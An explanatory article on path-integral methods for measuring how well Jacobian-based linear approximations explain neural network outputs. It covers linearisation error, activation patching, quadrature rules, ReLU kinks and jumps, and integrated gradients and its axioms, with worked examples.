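# Path-integral methods for assessing linear approximations of neural network outputs

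## What is a linear approximation of a network, and what is it used to explain?

A linear approximation of a neural network replaces the network, near one chosen input, with a linear function that has the same output and rates of change at that input. Researchers use these approximations to explain what networks do because a linear function is easy to read. Each input variable has a coefficient, whose size shows how much that variable affects the output. This is called a local linear explanation. Because the network is not linear, the explanation can be no better than the approximation. Path-integral methods measure how good the approximation is. They add up the network's derivatives along a path from one input to another, which gives the exact change in output, and compare this with the change the linear function predicts.

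### Gradient, Jacobian and linear estimate

A neural network turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel and returns one score per class. In the usual description, given by Liu and Chu (2026) in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, the network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function f.

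When f has a single output, its gradient at an input a is the list of partial derivatives there. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only one input coordinate changes. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each of them, and the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines the Jacobian J(a) as the matrix whose rows are these gradients. For a second input b, the linear estimate of the change in output is J(a)(b − a), and the linear approximation of the output at b is f(a) + J(a)(b − a). The linearisation error is the exact change f(b) − f(a) minus the linear estimate.

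By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a layered network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) writes the Jacobian of one layer as DW, where W holds the weights and D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron's current value. W is the same for every input, so in a plain feedforward network the Jacobian varies between inputs only because the slopes in D change.

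A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its outputs are y₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ and y₂ = 3h₁ − h₂. At a = (2, 1), the hidden neurons are 3 and 1, and the outputs are 5 and 8. Both neurons are above zero, so both ReLU slopes are 1, and the Jacobian has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 4). The table compares the linear approximation's predictions with the true outputs for two moves from a that change only x₂.

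| Move from (2, 1) to | Linear estimate of the change in (y₁, y₂) | Exact change | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | (−0.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 4) | (−3, 12) | (1, 10) | (4, −2) |

The estimate is exact for the short move. For the long move, it is off by a fifth on y₂ and has the wrong sign on y₁, predicting a fall of 3 when the output rises by 1. This happens because h₂ reaches zero at x₂ = 2 and stays there, so y₁ rises with x₂ beyond that point instead of falling. The entries of J(a) do not indicate how far away that point is.

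### Pixels, tokens and activations as inputs

The "input" in these definitions can be something other than what a user feeds into the network. For text it has to be, because we can't differentiate with respect to a word. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. A derivative with respect to text means a derivative with respect to these embeddings.

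One can also split the network at an intermediate layer and linearize only the later part. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) writes the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the layers before the split and h the layers after it, and differentiates h at the internal activation g(x). Everything above applies to h, with the activation as its input. One can therefore test a linear approximation at any layer, and it may hold at some layers but not others.

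A natural place to split a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position, the model keeps a vector that is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials to produce the probabilities of the next token.

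Many experiments need a single number as the output, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than the alternatives. It cancels out any part of the model that raises both logits equally, and it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. Probability is far from linear, since adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Part of the linearisation error may therefore come from the researcher's choice of output rather than from the layers under study.

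### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the exact effect of an internal change by making the change and running the model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one chosen activation with the saved value, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer or component shows where in the model the difference between the two landmarks affects the output.

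Let M be the measured output as a function of the chosen activation, a the activation's original value, and a + δ its value from the other prompt. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines the true effect as M(a + δ) − M(a) and compares it with the linear estimate, δ multiplied by the gradient of M at a. The difference between them is again the linearisation error, here for a function whose input is an intermediate activation.

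*Test, then Route* (2026) uses the method to study how language models carry out if-then rules in their prompts. It copies the residual-stream vector at the last token from a donor prompt into a base prompt, one layer at a time. The score is the change in the base prompt's logit difference as a fraction of the gap between it and the donor's, so 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means the logit difference moved all the way to the donor's.

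Activation patching involves no approximation, but its result holds only for one replacement in one run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Putting the corrupted value of A into a clean run switches C off, but putting the clean value of A into a corrupted run leaves C off because B is still corrupted. If the model were linear, the two patches would have equal and opposite effects, so the asymmetry is a sign of nonlinearity that a researcher can observe without computing a derivative.

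The drawback is the amount of computation required, because each component needs its own run and a large model has many components. The Jacobian is appealing because a single backward pass computes a gradient containing the derivatives for all of them.

### What people conclude from a Jacobian

The best-known use of a linear approximation is to rank an image's pixels by how much they matter to a class score. In a linear classifier, the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the score at the given image and treats it as the weights of a linear classifier that approximates the network near that image. The size of the derivative at each pixel, taking the largest value over the colour channels, gives a saliency map.

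Simonyan and colleagues expected the highlighted pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to find objects. Their error rate in a 2013 localisation contest was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was built for the task. Their network had learned only from image labels, not object positions. The result suggests that pixels with large derivatives tend to sit on or near the object, but it doesn't establish how much the score would change if someone replaced those pixels with others.

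*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes several scores of the same family for text. One is the length of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding. Another, the contrastive gradient, differentiates the difference between the model's outputs for two candidate words, to show why the model prefers one over the other. A third multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself. Up to sign, this product equals the linear estimate of how the output would change if the embedding were set to zero, which is a large change. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests this "input times gradient" score, among other methods, on language models and describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of varying the input.

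Other work uses linear approximations to draw conclusions about parts of the network. Moon uses Jacobians at one input to score each hidden neuron by how strongly the input moves it and how strongly it moves the output, and suggests internal directions with low scores as candidates for pruning. Pruning removes a direction entirely, so the proposal assumes that the linear approximation holds well beyond a small disturbance. Moon's own examples give some reason for caution, because the dominant direction shifts to a different set of neurons at an input where the neurons are close to saturation. In language models, attribution patching uses the linear estimate instead of a patched run to find which component caused an answer. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages Jacobians over many prompts to list the words that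 an activation favours.

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that explanation methods throughout the field rely on linearity. The popular methods they survey differ in what they treat as linear (the network near one input, its later layers, or the way contributions add up), but all use a linear model of some kind.

### Infinitesimal changes and actual differences

These uses rely on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the Jacobian at a gives the network's response to infinitesimal changes around a, which is true by definition wherever the derivative exists. The second is that the Jacobian at a accounts for the difference between the outputs at a and at another actual input b. This is an empirical claim about a particular network and pair of inputs, and it can be false, as it was for y₁ in the small network above.

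Taylor's theorem guarantees that the linearisation error shrinks faster than the distance between a and b as b approaches a. It does not bound the error for a given b unless one also knows how quickly the Jacobian changes between a and b. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) points out that for ReLU networks, the linear approximation is exact within some small neighbourhood of almost every input. But the size of that neighbourhood depends on the input, and Taylor's theorem does not give it.

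Differences between actual inputs are never infinitesimal. The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255 of a colour channel's range, and the smallest edit to a prompt swaps one token for another, which moves an embedding by a fixed, often large distance. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that the gradient gives the true response to infinitesimal changes, but warn against concluding that it identifies the causes of a prediction. They add that hardly anyone wants to know why a network's output for one image differs from its output for an imperceptibly different one.

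*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient at a point doesn't reflect the input's effect over a larger distance. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output changes by 1, entirely because of x. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so an explanation based on it gives x no role. The gradient is correct that small changes in x near 2 have no effect, but it can't be used to explain the change in output between x = 0 and x = 2.

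Recent work on language models still takes this step. Liu and Chu study why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. They expand the log probability of the correct answer around the hidden state of one prompt and drop the remainder, because they assume that prompts with the same meaning lie close together. But in Llama 3.2 3B, on a set of science questions, they find that the distance between the two prompts' hidden states grows from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The approximation could still be accurate in the late layers, since less of the network, and so perhaps less nonlinearity, lies between the hidden state and the output, but closeness no longer justifies dropping the remainder there.

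Liu and Chu use the linear term to derive an upper bound on the change in log probability, which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states. Because they drop the remainder, this product bounds the linear estimate but not necessarily the change itself. The product is still informative, since they find that it correlates strongly with an established measure of prompt sensitivity, but we can't tell from that correlation how large the dropped remainder was.

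The error is easy to measure by running the network on both inputs and comparing the difference in outputs with the linear estimate. This gives the size of the error but not its source. In the small network above, it would show that the estimate for y₁ was off by 4, but not that the neuron switched off at x₂ = 2. To find that point, one has to follow the Jacobian along the path from a to b. The integral of the Jacobian over this path equals the exact change in output.

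## Why does integrating the Jacobian along a path give the exact change in output?

Suppose we cut the path from a to b into many short steps and use the Jacobian at the start of each step to make a linear estimate of the change in output over that step. The Jacobian hardly changes over a short step, so each estimate is nearly right, and their sum is close to the full change in output. As the steps shrink, the sum approaches both the exact change and the path integral of the Jacobian, so the two are equal.

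### The identity and its proof

A path is a function γ that gives a point γ(t) in the input space for every t from 0 to 1, with γ(0) = a and γ(1) = b. Its derivative γ′(t) is the direction and speed of travel at t. Along the path, the network's output is g(t) = f(γ(t)), which depends only on the number t. By the chain rule, its rate of change is g′(t) = J(γ(t))γ′(t), the Jacobian at the current point times the direction of travel. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is f(b) − f(a). Hence

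f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ J(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt.

The simplest path is the straight line γ(t) = a + tδ, where δ = b − a. Here γ′(t) equals δ at every t, so δ comes out of the integral:

f(b) − f(a) = J̄δ, where J̄ = ∫₀¹ J(a + tδ) dt.

The matrix J̄ is the path-averaged Jacobian. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) state this result for deep networks in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* and use it to bound the distance between a network's outputs for two inputs. An average of matrices can't stretch a vector by more than the largest stretch factor among them, so the distance between the outputs is at most the distance between the inputs times the largest stretch factor of any Jacobian in the region. From this they derive a minimum distance between a correctly classified training image and the nearest input that the network assigns to another class.

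The small network from the previous section has only two Jacobians on the line from (2, 1) to (2, 4). For the first third of the line, the Jacobian has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 4). After h₂ switches off at x₂ = 2, it has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3). Weighting them by one third and two thirds gives a path-averaged Jacobian with the rows (5/3, 1/3) and (8/3, 10/3). Multiplying this by δ = (0, 3) gives the exact change in output, (1, 10). The first Jacobian alone would give (−3, 12), and the second would give (3, 9).

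### ReLU kinks and activations that jump

The proof assumes that f has a derivative all along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this can fail in networks that use ReLU or max functions. ReLU, for example, has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. This usually doesn't affect the result, because a path typically crosses kinks at isolated values of t, which contribute nothing to the integral. The output is also continuous at those points, so the changes before and after each crossing still add up to the total. Sokolić and colleagues set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, noting that the set of affected inputs has zero volume.

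But a path can also run along a kink. For f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), every point on the line x₁ = x₂ is a kink, even though the line has zero area in the plane. To handle such cases, Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, define a generalised derivative as anything whose integral along every path gives the change in the function. They prove that automatic differentiation, the layer-by-layer procedure software uses to compute derivatives, has this property for the continuous functions that ordinary networks are built from. In the example, software that sets ReLU's slope at zero to s returns the gradient (s, −s) on the line. The dot product of this gradient with the direction of travel, (1, 1), is zero for any s, which is correct because f stays at zero along the line.

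The derivative that software returns at a kink can be wrong. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns 0 at x = 0. The integral is still right because a path that crosses x = 0 is there only for an instant, and on a path that stays there x doesn't change, so the wrong slope is multiplied by zero. For functions with several outputs, the matching rule in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) is that the product of two functions' generalised Jacobians is a generalised Jacobian of their composition.

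The function must be continuous, however, and Sundararajan and colleagues make this a condition of their version of the identity. Some activation functions are not continuous. For example, JumpReLU, which some sparse autoencoders use to break a model's activations into features, outputs zero up to a threshold and the input itself above it. With a threshold of 1, moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2. But the derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so its integral is only 1, and the jump at the threshold accounts for the rest. The continuous function ReLU(x − 1) has the same derivative everywhere except at x = 1, but its output rises by only 1. A method that uses only derivatives therefore can't tell the two functions apart, however small its steps.

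A top-k activation, which keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the others to zero, jumps when two entries swap rank. Take k = 1 and the vector (1, x). As x passes 1, the output switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If later layers only add the two entries, their sum doesn't jump, but with other weights the network's output does. To restore the identity, one adds the jumps separately:

f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ J(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps,

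where each jump is the output just after the switch minus the output just before it. Finding the jumps means recording which units switch along the path and running the network on either side of each switch.

### The linearisation error as an integral

On the straight line, the linear estimate J(a)δ is what the integral would give if the Jacobian kept its starting value all the way. Subtracting it from the exact change leaves the linearisation error:

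f(b) − f(a) − J(a)δ = ∫₀¹ [J(a + tδ) − J(a)] δ dt.

The error is therefore the Jacobian's change from its starting value, multiplied by δ and integrated along the path. Changes in the Jacobian that leave its product with δ unchanged don't affect the error, so a network can be strongly nonlinear near a and still be linear along this line.

A limit on how fast the Jacobian can change gives a limit on the error. Suppose the Jacobian is L-Lipschitz, meaning moving the input by a distance r changes the Jacobian by at most Lr. The point a + tδ is a distance t|δ| from a, so the integrand is at most Lt|δ|². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so the error is at most (L/2)|δ|², a bound that quadruples when the distance between the inputs doubles.

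If f has second derivatives, we can also estimate the error. For one output, let H be the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) at a. The gradient at a + tδ differs from the gradient at a by about tHδ, which contributes tδᵀHδ to the integrand. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives ½δᵀHδ, the leading term of the error. This term depends only on the curvature in the direction δ. A network with several outputs has one such term for each output.

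*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) applies this argument to transformers. Zhang changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to a few of its internal activations, and uses Jacobians to choose where to add them and how strongly. The theorem bounds the linearisation error by half a curvature constant times the squared size of the intervention. It assumes such a constant exists for the allowed interventions, but doesn't give its value. So after using the linear estimate to choose an intervention, Zhang runs the original model with it and measures the result.

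The Lipschitz bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their Jacobian jumps at every kink and no finite L works on a line that crosses one. The integral formula for the error still holds. The Hessian describes curvature only at the starting point, and the curvature can change further along. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Step in the Right Place*, observed this in a language model that refines continuous vectors and then decodes them into token probabilities. They moved the final vector away from a reference point in 96 directions and measured the change in the probabilities by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. KL divergence has a slope of zero at the reference, so its second-order term is the leading one. The correlation between this term and the true divergence was 0.975 at 5% of the full displacement, 0.925 at 10%, and weaker further out. Even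 a high correlation doesn't show that the term had the right size.

### Computing the integral for tanh from 0 to 2

Another common activation function, tanh, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.964 at x = 2, while its slope, 1 − tanh²x, falls from 1 to 0.071. The linear estimate is therefore 2.0 using the slope at the start, about twice the exact change, and 0.141 using the slope at the end, about a seventh of the exact change. The second estimate is so low because tanh has nearly levelled off by x = 2, a problem that *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls saturation.

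The bounds above are of limited use here. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77, so the error of the linear approximation at the start is at most 1.54, and the actual error is 1.04. The Hessian term is worse because the second derivative of tanh at 0 is zero, which gives an error estimate of zero.

Sampling the slope at better places helps much more. Using only the slope at the midpoint, x = 1, gives an estimate of 0.840. If we divide the interval into four steps of 0.5, the slopes at their midpoints are 0.940, 0.597, 0.280 and 0.114. Multiplying each by 0.5 and adding gives 0.965, which is off by about 0.001. The table compares the errors of this midpoint rule with those of two other rules, where the error is the computed sum minus the exact change.

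| Rule | Slope used on each step | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | At the start | 1.036 | 0.230 | 0.115 |
| Midpoint | In the middle | −0.124 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |
| Trapezoid | Average of start and end | 0.107 | −0.0028 | −0.0007 |

The left-endpoint sum with K steps is a chain of K linear estimates, and with K = 1 it is the ordinary linear estimate. Each step has length |δ|/K, so by the bound above its error is at most (L/2)(|δ|/K)². The K errors therefore add up to at most L|δ|²/(2K), and doubling the number of steps halves this bound. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for curved paths.

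The midpoint rule does better because the errors within each step largely cancel. If the slope is falling, the middle value is too low for the first half of the step and too high for the second. The remaining error depends on how the slope curves, and *Quantum Box-Muller Transform* (2026) proves that its leading part is at most M(b − a)³/(24n²) for n steps on an interval from a to b, where M bounds the second derivative of the function being integrated. Doubling the number of steps thus divides the error by about four. The trapezoid rule converges at the same rate, but its error is about twice as large and has the opposite sign. Simpson's rule gives the midpoint sum twice the weight of the trapezoid sum so that their errors largely cancel. For tanh with four steps, Simpson's rule gives 0.96402, and the exact value is 0.96403.

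*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* tests these rates on a sum of ten sine functions, one for each input coordinate, using 50,000 random inputs and between 10 and 200 steps. The error fell in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.9967 for the left-endpoint sum and −2.0004 for the midpoint sum, which almost exactly match the predicted powers of −1 and −2.

These rates are for smooth functions. When a path crosses a ReLU kink, the slope changes abruptly within a step, and the midpoint rule does not account for where in the step this happens. For y₁ in the small network, where the exact change is 1, the midpoint rule gives 1.5 with four steps, 0.75 with eight and 1.125 with sixteen. The error halves with each doubling instead of falling by a factor of four. Midpoint and trapezoid sums can still be the better choice in practice. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural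 Networks* (2019) computes the exact integral from the network's linear pieces and compares left, right and trapezoid sums with it on three image classifiers. It recommends the trapezoid rule.

The steps along the path don't have to be equal. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) shows that the error of each left-endpoint step is about half the integrand's rate of change there times the square of the step's length. It places the sampling points to minimise the total error, which requires shorter steps where the integrand changes quickly. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also uses uneven steps, because when most of the output change happens on a short stretch of the path, a few evenly spaced points may nearly all miss it. These steps improved the paper's own variant of the integral but made little difference to the ordinary one.

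### Checking the sum

The number of steps needed to approximate the integral depends on the network. Sundararajan and colleagues computed the integral for integrated gradients, their method for dividing an output change among the input coordinates. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

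When the integral is exact, the shares that integrated gradients gives to the coordinates add up to the output change, a property called completeness. Running the network on a and b gives this change directly, so one can compare it with the computed sum and increase the number of steps if they disagree. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical integration error. The exact integral leaves no gap, so any gap must come from replacing the integral with a finite sum.

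The same work includes a network for which the gap disappears. Its four blocks use only linear and quadratic operations, so along a straight line the output is a polynomial of degree at most 16 and its slope has degree at most 15. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses both the positions and the weights of the sampling points, integrates this slope exactly with eight points. In the experiment, the error fell to the level of rounding error at eight points, as predicted. ReLU, softmax and most normalisation layers aren't polynomials, so ordinary networks don't have this guarantee.

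A small gap is necessary for accurate shares but doesn't guarantee them, because an overestimate for one coordinate can cancel an underestimate for another. If the gap remains as the steps get smaller, either the network has a jump somewhere on the path or the code that computes the derivatives has a mistake.

### One product per step instead of a full matrix

At each of the hundreds of points along the path, the integral requires only the product of the Jacobian with the direction of travel. This Jacobian-vector product has one entry per output, while the full Jacobian has about 150 million entries for a classifier with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) is about computing such products efficiently.

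Software can compute the product of the Jacobian and the input change δ without building the Jacobian, by carrying δ through the network one layer at a time. In the small network at (2, 1), δ = (0, 3) changes the inputs to the two hidden neurons by 3 and −3. Both ReLU slopes are 1, so the hidden neurons change by the same amounts, and applying the output weights gives 3 − 6 = −3 for y₁ and 9 + 3 = 12 for y₂. Beyond x₂ = 2, the second slope is 0, so the hidden changes are 3 and 0 and the product is (3, 9). Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network, regardless of how many inputs and outputs the network has.

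If only one output matters, such as a logit difference, a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every input coordinate. Multiplying the gradient by δ entry by entry and summing gives the same number as the Jacobian-vector product, and the individual products are the contributions of each coordinate. A forward product covers all outputs at once but doesn't give this breakdown. Either way, a left-endpoint or midpoint sum with K steps needs K derivative computations. The full matrix is needed only for the path-averaged Jacobian itself, for instance to compare its entries with those of J(a).

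### What does the integral add to two forward passes?

The integral is useful because it breaks up the total change in output, so we can see where along the path the linear estimate goes wrong and which input coordinates are responsible. If we only need the total, we can get it from two forward passes, which take far less computation.

Stopping the integral at some t gives the error accumulated up to that point. For y₁ in the small network, the accumulated error is zero until a third of the way along and then grows steadily to 4, which shows that the error comes from h₂ switching off. Running the network at intermediate points and comparing each output with the linear approximation would give the same profile, but dividing the error among the input coordinates requires derivatives along the path. For example, the function x₁ + tanh(x₂) changes by 2.964 between (0, 0) and (2, 2), while the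 linear estimate is 4. Two forward passes are enough to find the error of −1.036, and the partial derivatives along the path show that all of it comes from x₂, since the derivative with respect to x₁ never changes. When the coordinates interact, how the error is divided among them also depends on the path.

Breaking up the total also reveals errors that cancel. For example, f(x) = x + (1 − cos 2πx)/2π rises by exactly 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope at 0 is also 1, so the linear estimate of the total change is exact. But the slope is 1 + sin 2πx, which climbs to 2 at x = ¼ and falls to 0 at x = ¾. By the halfway point, the function has risen by 0.818 instead of the predicted 0.5, and a smaller rise in the second half cancels this error. A researcher who compared only the endpoints would wrongly conclude that the function is linear between them.

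For this reason, one number is not enough to describe how good a linear estimate is. The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the exact change. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the exact change measures whether the estimate points in the right direction, and is 1 if it does. The mean deviation of the Jacobian along the path is

∫₀¹ |[J(a + tδ) − J(a)] δ| dt,

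where taking the length before integrating prevents deviations in opposite directions from cancelling. The mean deviation is never smaller than the length of the linearisation error, and any excess over it is due to cancellation. The table gives the three measures for the examples so far, with the mean deviation divided by the length of the exact change.

| Example | Relative error | Cosine | Relative mean deviation |
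|---|---|---|---|
| tanh from 0 to 2 | 1.07 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Small network from (2, 1) to (2, 4) | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| x + (1 − cos 2πx)/2π from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |

With a single output, the cosine shows only whether the linear estimate has the right sign. When there are several outputs, it helps to know how much of the error is parallel to the exact change and how much is perpendicular. For this we can use progress, a measure Zhang uses to compare the effect of an intervention with its target. Here the effect is the linear estimate and the target is the exact change, so progress is their dot product divided by the squared length of the exact change. For the small network it equals 1.16, so the estimate goes 16% too far in the direction of the exact change, and the remaining error is perpendicular to it.

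All of these measures except the mean deviation depend only on the endpoints and the Jacobian at a. When the exact change is close to zero, the relative measures become unstable and the absolute error is more informative.

### Why the total doesn't depend on the path

The proof of the identity works for any path from a to b, and f(b) − f(a) doesn't depend on the path, so all such paths give the same total. For example, the gradient of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the rate of change at t is 2t, which integrates to 1. If we instead raise x₁ to 1 first and then x₂, the output stays at 0 on the first leg and rises by 1 on the second. The total is the same, but the two coordinates contribute different shares of it. Equivalently, the integral around any closed loop is zero, and Bolte and Pauwels use this property to define a generalised derivative.

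Derivatives have this property, but vector and matrix fields in general do not. If we replace the gradient in the example with the field (2x₂, x₁), the integral is 1.5 along the straight line, 1 when x₁ changes first, and 2 when x₂ changes first. In a smooth gradient, the rate at which the first entry changes with x₂ must equal the rate at which the second entry changes with x₁, because both rates are the same second derivative of f. Here the rates are 2 and 1, so the field is not the gradient of any function.

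The difference matters when a network learns a Jacobian directly. *JacNet* (Lorraine and Hossain, 2019) trains a network to output the Jacobian of an unknown function, then integrates that output from a known point to recover the function. Imposing conditions on the Jacobian, for example that it is always invertible, can then guarantee that the recovered function is invertible too. But nothing in the method forces the learned matrices to be the derivative of a single function. Lorraine and Hossain acknowledge that with more than one input dimension, the result may depend on the path, and they leave the problem to future work. Their experiments learn only functions of one variable, for which the integral depends only on the endpoints.

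One way to tolerate the problem is to always use the same path. *A Hyperbolic Neural Closure for M1 Radiation Transfer* (2026) learns a Jacobian for a radiation simulation and always integrates it along the straight line from the origin to recover the pressure, although other paths could give slightly different values. Training makes the result on this line match known pressures, so its accuracy there comes from the data and not from the identity.

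*Learning a Resolution-Consistent Jacobian Field for Bio-Inspired Rigid-Soft Finger* (2026) trains a model of how a robot finger's Jacobian changes within each control step, so that the Jacobian's integral over the step matches the displacement that sensors recorded. The paper makes the same argument made here about linear estimates, that the Jacobian at the start of a step isn't enough to predict a finite movement. But many different Jacobian fields have the same integral over a step, so matching the displacement doesn't establish that the learned Jacobian is right at each point along the way.

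Automatic differentiation rules this problem out for a continuous network's own Jacobian. Integrating around a closed loop is then another test of the computation, since the result should approach zero as the steps shrink.

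## Does the choice of path change the explanation?

The total change in output from a to b is the same along every path, but different paths can divide it differently among the input coordinates. Coordinate i's share along a path γ is the part of the integral due to movement in that coordinate, ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt. The table gives the shares for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 1.

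| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detour through (0, 5) and (1, 5) | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Gradient at (0, 0) times the difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) times the difference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows use a single gradient, so their sums are wrong. At (0, 0), neither coordinate has any effect because the other one is zero. At (1, 1), each coordinate gets credit for the whole change.

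The paths give different shares because the coordinates interact. By Green's theorem, the shares of x₁ on two paths that don't cross differ by the integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the region between them. Here the mixed derivative is 1, so the difference is the area of that region. The two axis-by-axis routes enclose the unit square, so their shares differ by 1. The straight line cuts the square in half, so its share differs from each of theirs by 1/2. For a function such as x₁ + tanh(x₂), the mixed derivative is zero and every path gives the same shares.

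### Integrated gradients and its axioms

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the straight line. The share of coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(a + tδ) dt,

which is its entry in the path-averaged gradient times its own change. The input b is the one to explain, and a is a reference input called the baseline. Since nobody knows the true shares for a deep network, Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms, properties they think any such division should have:

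- Sensitivity: if a and b differ in one coordinate and their outputs differ, that coordinate has a non-zero share.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input have the same shares.
- Completeness: the shares add up to f(b) − f(a).
- Dummy: a coordinate that never affects the output has a share of zero.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their shares.
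- Symmetry: if swapping two coordinates never changes the output, and the two are equal at a and equal at b, they have equal shares.

A single gradient fails the sensitivity axiom wherever the function has levelled off. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass finite differences back through the layers. Finite differences don't obey the chain rule, so both methods fail implementation invariance.

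Sundararajan and colleagues then argue that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They take this from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Part of the reasoning is that if two functions have the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ, their difference doesn't depend on xᵢ, so by the dummy and linearity axioms xᵢ has the same share in both. The share of xᵢ can therefore depend only on ∂f/∂xᵢ. In Friedman's setting, the share is a weighted sum of that derivative over the box between a and b, and completeness requires the weights for different coordinates to come from the same path or the same average of several paths. Sundararajan and colleagues add symmetry to choose among the paths, and conclude that only the straight line satisfies it.

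### What was wrong with the uniqueness proofs

Neither step holds as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a project's cost never falls when a participant asks for more, so Friedman could require every share to be zero or positive. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative shares must be allowed. Without Friedman's restriction, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. The detour in the table is one such path. It gives x₂ a share of −4, even though x₁x₂ never falls as two positive inputs rise. The same gap undermined two later uniqueness proofs.

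As a repair, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that no share may be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from a to b, meaning a path on which no coordinate reverses direction. With this axiom, the only methods left are averages over monotone paths. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the network's output non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part. The result covers ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the original axioms alone guarantee an average over paths of some kind.

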